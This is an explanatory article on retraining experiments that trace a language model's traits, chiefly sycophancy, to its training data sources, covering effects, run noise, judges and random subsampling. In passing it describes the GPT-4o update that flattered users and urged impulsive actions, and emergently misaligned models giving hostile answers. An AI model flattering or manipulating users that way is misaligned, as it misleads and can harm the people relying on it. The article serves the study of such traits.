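# How to design retraining experiments that trace a model's traits to its training data

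## Attributing a trait to a data source by retraining

Training data attribution is the study of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. For a large language model, the question is usually which of dozens of named collections of training data to change when the finished model shows an unwanted tendency. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model on a different selection of the collections and measure the tendency again. This gives causal evidence, because the experimenter changes the data and holds the rest of the recipe fixed, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside the network. Every observation requires a training run, so the choice of selections matters a great deal.

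In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT product, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of the changes were not data sources. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. This is an informed guess, because the post reports no retraining with one change removed. Retraining could test the guess, but if it is right, testing the changes one by one would not have been enough.

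### Stages, sources and runs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data, often with a lot of mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to train the model to favour the preferred one in each pair. SFT and DPO are part of post-training, which often ends with reinforcement learning.

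Later training stages use far less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion. The version for ordinary chat then used about 2.15 million prompts for SFT and 260,000 for DPO.

A source is a named part of the training data, such as a dataset, a task type or a web domain, that an experiment can include, leave out or resize as a unit. The SFT data for that chat version of Olmo 3 comes from 22 datasets. The largest has 310,572 prompts for verifiable reasoning, and the smallest has 69 hard-coded prompts. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the data. For example, four of the 22 datasets are collections of mathematics problems, and someone interested in sycophancy could reasonably treat them as one source.

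A run consists of training the model once, on a chosen set of sources with one random seed, and then measuring the trait rate, which is the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model shows the trait. Two runs on the same sources will not give exactly the same rate, because the seed differs and the number of test prompts is finite. The spread between them is the run noise. Runs also have to match in everything except the sources. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys evidence that the result of training depends on the order of the examples and on earlier phases of training, so each run should start from the same checkpoint and order its data by the same rule.

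Experimenters need to define the trait as carefully as the data sources, because one label can cover behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two such forms of sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints. Every base model (a model before post-training) already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one. An experimenter who varies only the post-training sources is therefore much more likely to explain the second behaviour than the first.

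### An example with seven sources

Suppose a developer has seven post-training sources: A, preference-style chat (responses that users tended to like); B, general chat; C, code; D, mathematics; E, safety refusals; F, role-play; and G, long documents. The numbers that follow are invented. The sycophancy rate depends only on A and B, but the developer does not know this. When the developer leaves a source out of a run, nothing replaces it, so the run is shorter. (Many real experiments keep the total amount of data fixed, which changes the meaning of an effect.) The run noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

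It is convenient to code a present source as +1 and an absent one as −1. The true rates, before noise, are then:

| A | B | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | 22% |
| −1 | +1 | 14% |
| +1 | +1 | 34% |

Source A is an illustration, not evidence about real models. Making preference-style chat the largest cause follows a common suspicion that may be wrong. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. After SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons.

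How much of the 34% comes from A? The developer could mean at least three things by this.

Removing A from the full set lowers the rate from 34% to 14%. This 20-point drop is the leave-one-out effect, the relevant number for a developer who has a finished recipe and is thinking of deleting a source from it.

Another effect is the add-one-in effect, the change from adding A to a set that lacks B. Here the rate rises 12 points, from 10% to 22%. This effect matters to someone building a recipe up from a small base.

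The third is the main effect, which is the change in the trait rate when a source goes from absent to present, averaged over all combinations of the other sources. The average rate is (22 + 34)/2 = 28% with A present and (10 + 14)/2 = 12% with A absent, so A's main effect is 16 percentage points. Sources C to G do not affect the rate, so averaging over them too gives the same result.

| | Leave-one-out from the full set | Add-one-in without the other | Main effect |
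|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 8 |

All of these numbers are correct, and they differ because A has a larger effect when B is present. The interaction of two sources is half the difference between one source's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent, here (20 − 12)/2 = 4 points. Using B's effects gives the same result, (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The leave-one-out effect is the main effect plus the interaction (for A, 16 + 4 = 20), and the add-one-in effect is the main effect minus the interaction (for A, 16 − 4 = 12).

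The whole table of rates fits in one formula. Writing a and b for the codes of A and B,

rate = 20 + 8a + 4b + 2ab.

The constant is the average of the four rates. Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two. Setting a = +1 and b = −1 gives 20 + 8 − 4 − 2 = 22, which matches the rate for that combination.

Removing both sources lowers the rate by 24 points, from 34% to 10%. The two leave-one-out effects sum to 32 points and the two add-one-in effects sum to 16, but the main effects sum to exactly 24. Main effects sum to the total whenever no interaction involves more than two sources, because the pairwise terms have the same value when all sources are present as when all are absent, so they cancel in the difference. This is a reason to prefer main effects for dividing a trait among its sources, although a developer about to delete one source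 should still look at its leave-one-out effect.

### One source at a time

Developers usually ablate one source at a time, keeping the others fixed and comparing the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, describes the procedure for mid-training data. To test a new source, the team trained a smaller model for a shorter time on a mixture that was half the new source and half the stable mixture from the previous large run. They used the results to guide their choice of the final mixture. Because the new source displaces part of the old data, the comparison reflects both the addition of the new data and the loss of the old.

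Ettinger and colleagues used a similar method. For mid-training, they combined 5 billion tokens of a candidate source with 5 billion tokens of web text and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They assessed 25 mathematics sources in 80 such short runs. For SFT, they started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category. For the chat version, adding real chatbot conversations raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding instruction-following data raised the score on IFEval, which tests that skill, from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. A source that developers include for one purpose can easily change other behavior too, which is how models pick up unwanted traits.

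*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier post-training recipe from the same institute, reports leave-one-out experiments. Its team removed the safety data, the real conversations, the persona-based data and the mathematics data from the final SFT mixture, each in a separate run. Without the safety data, only the safety average changed much. The team concluded that the safety data was generally "orthogonal" to the rest. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that this source has little effect on the other skills when all the other sources are present. Testing whether its effect on safety depends on another source, such as the chat data, would require a run with both removed.

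For the seven-source example, leave-one-out takes eight runs, one with the full set and seven with one source missing. Ignoring noise, the developer would measure 14% without A, 22% without B, and 34% in the other six runs. If effects added up, removing both A and B should leave 14 + 22 − 34 = 2%, but the true figure is 10%. Add-one-in, which starts from no sources, also takes eight runs and also predicts too low a figure. It predicts 22 + 14 − 10 = 26% for A and B together, but the true figure is 34%. That resembles OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which separate checks looked fine but the combination did not. Neither set of eight runs can reveal these errors, because neither contains all four combinations of A and B.

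Noise makes it somewhat worse. Every comparison in a leave-one-out experiment uses the same full-set run as its baseline. If that run scores 3 points too high by chance, all seven sources look 3 points more harmful than they are, including the five that do nothing.

Developers know that combining data sources can have unexpected effects. After testing sources individually, Ettinger and colleagues ran five main rounds of what they call integration tests, which are full 100-billion-token training runs on candidate mixtures. These tests are a sensible way to catch a bad mixture before release, but they are less helpful for attribution because the mixtures differ in many sources at once, and a change between rounds could come from any of them.

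### Why not train on every subset?

Training on every possible subset of the sources would avoid all of this, but k sources have 2^k subsets. Seven sources give 128, the 16 named datasets in the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 give 65,536, and the 24 sources in its mid-training mixture give almost 17 million.

The Olmo 3 figures give a rough estimate of the cost. For SFT of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Each run therefore took about 9,200 GPU-hours, which costs about $18,000 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The average subset contains half the data, so an average run would cost about $9,000. Training on all 65,536 subsets would cost about $600 million, without repeating any runs to average out noise. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the whole model, including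 pretraining, at $2.75 million.

Most of that money would go toward information nobody needs. The 128 rates from seven sources determine 128 quantities: the overall average, 7 main effects, 21 interactions between two sources, and 99 interactions among three or more. In the example, only the average, the two main effects, and the interaction between A and B differ from zero. In statistics, a design is a plan for which subsets to train on, and a good one lets us estimate the quantities that matter with far fewer than 2^k runs.

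Designs that use few retraining runs assume that only a few sources matter for the trait and that interactions among three or more sources are small. Statisticians call this the sparsity-of-effects principle, though some use that name only for the first assumption and call the second hierarchical ordering. Both assumptions tend to hold in other experimental fields, but nothing guarantees that they hold for language models.

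The limited evidence seems moderately encouraging. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) studies fine-tuning mixtures of seven sources and predicts a model's accuracy on a withheld task from which sources were in the mixture. The presence of each source, without interactions, explained between 56% and 77% of the variance in mixtures left out of the fit. Adding all 21 pairwise products improved the predictions in both of the study's neuroscience conditions. Main effects therefore explained most of the variance, but particular pairs of sources also interacted. These results concern task accuracy and may not carry over to a trait like sycophancy. The pairwise model also had 29 parameters fit to only 52 mixtures, which leaves little data for detecting higher-order interactions.

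Either assumption can fail. Many sources may carry the same trait, so removing any one of them changes little. A trait may also need several sources together. If C, D and E raised the sycophancy rate only when all three were present, the rise would occur in 16 of the 128 subsets, and eight subsets drawn at random would include one of those on average.

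## Measuring the trait and the noise between runs

Any error in the measured trait rate carries over into the estimated effects, however the developer chooses the subsets. Some errors also depend on which sources are in the run, and these look exactly like real effects of those sources.

### What counts as showing the trait

The experimenter has to test every run on the same prompts and should choose them before seeing any results. The choice of prompts made a large difference in research on emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, give harmful or hostile answers to all kinds of questions. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, picked eight questions because the answers were interesting, and on these the trait rate was 20%. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, it was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026)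 point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

The prompts need a rubric, a written rule for deciding whether an answer shows the trait. "Gives up a correct answer when the user objects without a reason" works better than "is too agreeable", because two readers will mostly agree on whether an answer fits it. Some rubric items will still be bad. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chat models in Brazilian Portuguese, drops items that all 16 models pass or all fail, items that the two best models fail and the worst one passes, and items whose verdict changes when the same judge repeats the evaluation. These filters also work for trait experiments if the pilot models were trained on widely different sources. If all the pilot models come from the full recipe, an item they all fail might still be one whose result would change when a source is removed.

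A judge, usually another language model, then applies the rubric to each answer. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models score the same 100 completions. The judges agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), although one judge gave identical scores 94% of the time on a second pass. A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, so the experimenter should also compare a sample of verdicts with human labels.

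A judge with a constant error rate makes effects look smaller. Suppose it catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Removing A from the full seven-source recipe lowers the true rate from 34% to 14%, but the measured rate falls from 33.9% to 16.9%, so a 20-point effect is measured as 17 points. Errors that vary with the sources are worse because they can produce a measured effect even when the true rate hasn't changed.

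This happens most easily when a model stops answering as an assistant. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small Qwen model that seemed misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. Some of the answers judged misaligned were fiction in reply to a serious question, database queries, or incompetent advice. Giving the judge a description of the fine-tuning data and telling it to discount such answers lowered the misalignment rates. A researcher from the original emergent misalignment study commented that the problem is crucial when comparing models, which a source experiment always does. But if the judge prompt changes with the dataset, the measurement changes along with the sources, so one prompt that covers every kind of off-format answer would be safer.

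It also helps to report the share of coherent answers next to the trait rate. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that its small models are misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, coherence fell in every model after fine-tuning.

### Seeds and prompts

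Even with a sound measurement, some run noise remains. Its variance has two parts:

variance = seed variance + p(1 − p)/m

Here p is the true trait rate and m is the number of prompts, with one answer to each. The seed variance is the variance of the true rate across models that differ only in their seed, and the second term is the sampling variance of a proportion. At p = 20%, the average rate in the seven-source example, the sampling standard deviation with 400 prompts is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.2 points, the total is √(2² + 2.2²), or about 3 points, which is the run noise the example assumes.

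| Prompts per run | Sampling noise | Total noise, one run | Total noise, mean of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 6,400 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Past a few hundred prompts per run, only adding runs improves precision much. Four runs with 100 prompts each are as precise as one run with 6,400. Testing a prompt takes far less compute than training a run, so it makes sense to use enough prompts to bring the sampling noise below the spread between seeds, and to use the remaining compute for more runs.

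For a fixed prompt set, p(1 − p)/m is an upper limit on the variance of the measured rate. The formula is exact if every prompt triggers the trait one time in five, but if a fifth of the prompts always trigger it and the rest never do, asking the same model again gives 20% every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the randomness of the answers from the differences between questions. Only the randomness of the answers causes variation when the same model answers the same questions again, and averaging several answers per question reduces it.

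Using the same prompts in every run also makes comparisons more precise, because the differences between questions partly cancel. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two models need to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the comparison ignores which questions each got right. Comparing question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. None of this reduces the seed variance. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about sycophancy in general, and not just on these prompts, also has to allow for the choice of questions.

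### How much trained traits vary between seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and measured how often the models fulfilled 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the data, the rate ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, whereas the sampling error from using only 440 prompts would alone give about 2 points. Since this is the most extreme of many cases, the typical seed noise in the study must be smaller.

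Noise between runs can easily be larger than the effect of a change in data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studies a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between three seeds of one recipe than it did with any change of data or recipe in the study, which invalidated five conclusions already written down. The study estimates that establishing its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

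Those figures match a common rule of thumb:

runs per arm ≈ 16 × (run noise ÷ effect)²

The rule is for comparing two arms with a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Here it implies run noise of about 5 points. If the noise were 3 points, as in the seven-source example, detecting a 4-point effect would take nine runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point effect would take 36.

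Other measures in the Greek study varied little between seeds. The reasoning was entirely in Greek with all three seeds, though this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a share of 100% can't rise. The average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Noise estimates therefore don't transfer from one trait to another, and the experimenter has to measure the noise for the trait being studied.

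Reducing each run to a yes-or-no result discards information. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed to detect differences between agents that learn tasks in a grid world. Detecting a 5-point gap in score takes 43 seeds, and evaluating every run three times only reduces the number to 36, because most of the variance is between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gap in the share of seeds that learned the task at all takes 369 seeds.

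Yes-or-no verdicts like these are common in work on trained traits. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and reported that two became misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. Llama-3.1-70B was one of those three. With one seed, it scored 0.99 points lower on a ten-point alignment scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. With the other seed, it scored 2.06 points lower. Only the second difference was statistically significant, but the two results are closer than a "no" and a "yes" would imply.

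Earlier stages of training also contribute variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in non-refusal rates across 150 small models to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. An experiment that starts every run from one base checkpoint avoids the variation between pretraining runs, but its results may hold only for that checkpoint.

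Some studies repeat their runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), for example, uses three seeds to measure how much cognitive biases vary. But using a single seed is still common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses one for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, and *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses one for each fine-tuned model. Both papers acknowledge this limitation.

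A significance test that treats prompts as the only source of noise produces too many false positives. If the developer in the example compared two runs trained on identical sources, with 400 prompts each, such a test would show a significant difference 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 1,600 prompts, it would do so 42% of the time, because adding prompts reduces the test's estimate of the error but not the seed noise.

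Repeating runs is the obvious way to measure the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) ran one of its 16 configurations five times and the other 15 twice, then pooled the differences between repeats to estimate a run noise of 0.0036 nats, a unit of training loss. Lenth's method needs no repeats. It assumes that most effects are zero and infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects. Here it gave 0.0102 nats, presumably because too many of the effects were not zero. An estimate that high would have hidden real effects.

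Pooling is worthwhile because a standard deviation from three runs is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The pooled estimate uses 19 independent comparisons, and its interval runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose comparing runs that share a seed, so that the common randomness cancels. This only works if runs with the same seed err in the same direction. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two fine-tuning methods over 15 shared seeds and found a correlation of −0.36 between their results, so pairing widened the confidence interval. With only 15 seeds, that correlation could be chance. But pairing may help even less in source experiments, because changing the sources also changes which examples land in each batch.

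### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds training randomness into its definition of influence. A subset S of the training data is influential to the extent that someone who sees only the outcome of a run can tell whether S was in the data. The null hypothesis is that the model was trained on all the data, and the alternative is that S was left out. A test can wrongly conclude that S was left out, with probability α, or fail to detect that it was, with probability β. The lowest possible β for each α gives a trade-off curve.

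The curve contains information that the mean effect lacks. In the paper's example, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so the mean effects are equal. A developer who will retrain only once gains more reliably from removing the first, whereas one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second.

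If the outcomes with and without S follow normal distributions with the same spread, one number describes the whole curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In this case μ is the distance between the two means in units of run noise. In the seven-source example, leaving A out of the full set shifts the rate by 20 points and the run noise is 3 points, so μ is about 6.7 and one run is almost always enough to tell whether A was present. For a 3-point effect, μ would be 1, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the effect in a single run only 26% of the time. Panda and colleagues argue that trade-off curves approach this normal form when training consists of many similar small updates.

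Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it within one run. At intervals during training, it computes the gradient of the loss on a test example and compares it with the gradients from two random batches, one that includes S and one that excludes S. It uses the two sets of similarity scores in place of the two distributions of outcomes. Scores from an auxiliary model help correct for the correlation between successive steps.

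To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues planted 50 biased instructions on each of two topics in a fine-tuning dataset for Llama-3.1-8B. For one topic, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, another gradient-based method. f-INE's scores also varied less than LESS's across three training runs.

f-INE is still an attribution score, and it doesn't replace retraining. It measures fluctuations between batches and checkpoints within a run, and it's not clear that these match the differences between seeds. The algorithm also reports the largest μ over all decision thresholds, which pushes the score away from zero even for data that does nothing. For designing experiments, the definition seems more useful than the algorithm.

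### Percentages or log-odds

A trait rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and this alone can produce interactions between data sources. The log-odds of a rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), has no such limits. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a rate of 10% to 23%, a rate of 50% to 73%, and a rate of 90% to 96%. A source that adds the same amount to the log-odds in every run will therefore seem to have a larger effect in percentage points when the other sources have brought the rate closer to 50%.

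| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A without B | 12 | 0.93 |
| Effect of A with B | 20 | 1.15 |
| Ratio | 1.67 | 1.24 |

In percentage points, A's effect is 67% larger when B is present, but in log-odds it is only 24% larger. By this measure, most of the interaction comes from the choice of scale, but some of it remains. If the effects of A and B added up in log-odds, the two together would give a rate of 29%. This is closer to the true 34% than the 26% from adding percentage points, but it is still too low.

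Percentage points are the right scale for product decisions because the number of users who get a sycophantic answer is proportional to the rate. Log-odds are better for testing whether two sources act independently, for comparing models with very different starting rates, and often for predicting untested combinations when some rates are near 0% or 100%. Near those limits, however, small changes in the count cause large swings in log-odds, and a measured rate of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. The usual fix for a 0% rate is to add 0.5 to the counts of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.

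If one source raises the rate when another is absent and lowers it when the other is present, the reversal shows up on either scale. But most interactions can shrink, vanish or change sign depending on the scale, so the developer should choose the scale before looking at the results.

### When a value turns out to be refusal

A precise measurement can still capture the wrong trait. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tracked the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, through its training stages. The test has 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and the study ranked the values based on the model's choices. Such rankings describe some models much better than others. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) could predict 88.1% of new choices for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

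Olmo's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The fall may partly reflect fewer refusals, so a search for DPO data that taught the model to care less about each value could be misdirected. For some values, the answer that the rubric rates highest is usually a refusal. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining a request. The study calculated the fraction of each value's top-rated rubric answers that are refusals, and compared these fractions with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Many of the correlations were strong. They were positive for the Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

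In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop version of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the dataset alone to predict how the model's values would change during DPO. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. They then found that most of the change was a drop in the model's tendency to refuse. A source that teaches refusal could therefore seem to teach dozens of values at once.

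For the revised test, the team changed the instructions for generating the questions and rubrics so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer refused the questions and the rubric answers contained no refusals. Value changes on the new test still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. The team attributes the remaining correlation to a broader safety tendency that moves many values together. If so, it's doubtful whether those values should count as separate traits.

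The seven-source example could have the same problem. A refusal isn't sycophantic, so if source E made the model refuse a random quarter of the sycophancy prompts, a rate of 20% would drop to 15% without any change in how the model treats users' opinions. Excluding refusals only partly solves this, because each model is then scored on a different set of prompts. It is better to use prompts that hardly any model refuses and to record each run's refusal rate as a separate trait.

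### Many traits and many sources

Once the runs exist, measuring another trait takes little extra work, so experimenters tend to measure many. For example, Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, targeted behaviours as different as bold formatting and a liberal lean. Seven sources and ten traits make 70 effects to test. If none were real, a 5% threshold would still produce 3.5 false positives on average, and with independent tests the chance of at least one would be 97%. Testing all 265 values with the same seven sources would mean 1,855 effects and about 93 false positives. These would probably cluster, because all the traits are measured on the same runs. One odd run can shift dozens of related values together, which looks like a consistent pattern.

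The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 70 tests, an estimate has to be about 3.4 standard errors from zero to pass, instead of 2. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/70, and accepts that effect and all those before it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for suspicious sources, but a developer may prefer Bonferroni before deleting an expensive dataset.

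Narrowing the question before the first run helps more than any later correction. The developer should write down one main trait, the sources under test, and the smallest effect that would change a decision. That effect size and the noise between runs determine how many runs are needed. The same document should include the prompts, the rubric, the scale, the exact version of the judge, and the rules for refusals and incoherent answers.

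The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, also has to stay the same throughout the experiment. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, so a change in temperature halfway through could be mistaken for the effect of a training data source.

Chang and colleagues went further and fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting the result, before running the experiment. Other findings are still worth reporting as exploratory. A developer who wants to act on one of them can train a few more models with new seeds and test only that effect.

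## Random subsampling of sources

The simplest way to study all the sources at once is to pick the subsets at random. For each run, the developer includes each source independently with a fixed probability, called the inclusion fraction. The developer trains the model on the selected sources, measures the trait rate, and repeats this with a new draw. In the seven-source example with an inclusion fraction of one half, seven coin flips determine which sources a run includes. One run might train on A, C and F, where the true sycophancy rate is 22%, and the next on A, B and E, where it is 34%.

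The developer then fits a linear regression to the results:

predicted rate = θ₀ + θ_A·s_A + θ_B·s_B + … + θ_G·s_G

Here s_A is 1 in runs that include A and 0 in the others. The coefficient θ_A estimates how much the rate rises when A is added, averaged over the randomly sampled sets of other sources. At an inclusion fraction of one half, all 64 combinations of the other six sources are equally likely, so θ_A estimates the main effect, which is 16 points.

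Every run provides information about every source, because about half the runs include each source and the rest leave it out. With 32 runs, the standard error of each main effect is about 1.5 points. Leave-one-out with 32 runs could repeat each of its eight configurations four times, but the standard error of each effect would be 2.1 points. Without the regression, comparing the average rate with and without C would give a standard error of 3.4 points, because the presence or absence of A and B would act as noise.

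### Datamodels

The method comes from work on single training examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict an image classifier's output on one test image, given which training images it had learned from. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures with 50,000 training images, and trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of those images. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU. They also trained networks on other fractions of the images, including 1.5 million networks that each used 10%.

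For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. They chose the margin because recording only whether the answer was right would discard information about the network's confidence and work poorly with linear regression.

The regression used LASSO, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets most small coefficients to exactly zero, which makes sense if only a few training images matter for a given test image. An unpenalized fit to all 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than a penalized fit to 10,000.

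On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, which the team estimated by averaging 100 networks per subset. The team also ran a harder test, removing chosen images from the full training set, because the regression had not been fitted to data like that. For groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. For each of 300 test images, the team then used the datamodels to find a set of training images whose removal should make the network misclassify it. When they retrained without those images, the network misclassified the test image in more than 90% of cases. But the groups of 1,280 images were only 2.6% of the data, and removing one source out of seven is a much bigger change.

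A datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes this from which examples shaped one particular model, and notes that researchers often confuse the two. A developer with a sycophantic model can use random subsampling to learn which sources make models of this kind sycophantic. The sources that made that particular model sycophantic could differ, partly because data that comes later in training has more influence.

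Datamodels have also helped to choose pretraining data for language models. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used them to select the chunks of web text, from about 217 million, that were predicted to most improve performance on a few target tasks. Models trained on the selected text performed as well as models trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute. Choosing text that resembled a high-quality source did no better than random choice, so intuition about which data matters can be quite wrong. Retraining on random subsets would have taken far too much compute at this scale, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the datamodels' coefficients with TRAK, a gradient-based attribution score. The results are therefore evidence that linear datamodels are useful, but not evidence about retraining experiments.

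### From training examples to sources

Estimating the effects of a dozen or fewer sources should take far fewer runs than estimating the effects of individual images. Ilyas and colleagues used 300,000 runs to estimate 50,000 coefficients, or six runs per coefficient. At the same ratio, seven sources would take 48 runs, because they need eight coefficients, including the constant. A source is also much larger than an image, so its effect is more likely to stand out from the noise between runs.

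LASSO is usually unnecessary at this size, because ordinary least squares works as long as there are comfortably more runs than coefficients. Unlike ordinary least squares, LASSO pulls every coefficient towards zero, so it would understate A's 16 points. That bias is acceptable for finding which sources matter, but not for deciding whether an effect is large enough to act on.

Ilyas and colleagues made every subset exactly the same size, which is harmless with 50,000 images but causes a problem with seven sources. If every run used exactly four of the seven, the seven indicators would always add up to four. Adding a point to every source's coefficient and subtracting four from the constant would therefore leave all the predictions unchanged. The regression could rank the sources, but it could not determine whether any of them raised the trait rate. Including each source based on an independent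 coin flip avoids this problem.

Sparsity becomes useful again when there are hundreds or thousands of sources. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the average marginal effect of a source, which is the expected change in the outcome from adding it to a random subset of the others. If only k of N sources have an effect, their LASSO estimator needs a number of runs proportional to k log N. They tested it by planting poisoned examples and trying to find them, using c × k × log₂N runs with c between 8 and 48. In one test, they grouped 1.2 million ImageNet images by web address into 5,025 sources, five of which contained poisoned examples. About 740 runs were enough to find 78% of the poisoned sources with no false alarms.

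These runs took little compute because each one fine-tuned the finished model on a subset instead of training a new model from scratch. This shortcut is risky for a trait like sycophancy because the finished model has already learned from the sources that the run leaves out and may keep the trait.

For 12 sources of which three matter, the same formula gives between 86 and 516 runs. An ordinary regression on 12 sources has only 13 coefficients, so sparsity doesn't save any runs at this scale. The team's protection against false positives could still be useful. They give each source a knockoff, a dummy column drawn at random in the same way but with no effect on the training data. They select a source only if its coefficient is well above what the knockoffs produce by chance.

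### Choosing the inclusion fraction

When sources interact, the inclusion fraction p changes what the regression estimates. In the example, A raises the rate by 12 points without B and by 20 points with B. Since B is present in a fraction p of the runs, the coefficient of A is 12 + 8p. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) derives the general version of this shift by expanding the outcome around the full set of sources. The linear coefficients differ from the effects at the full set by an amount proportional to the interactions and to 1 − p.

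| Inclusion fraction | Coefficient of A | Runs needed, relative to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 19.2 | 2.8 |

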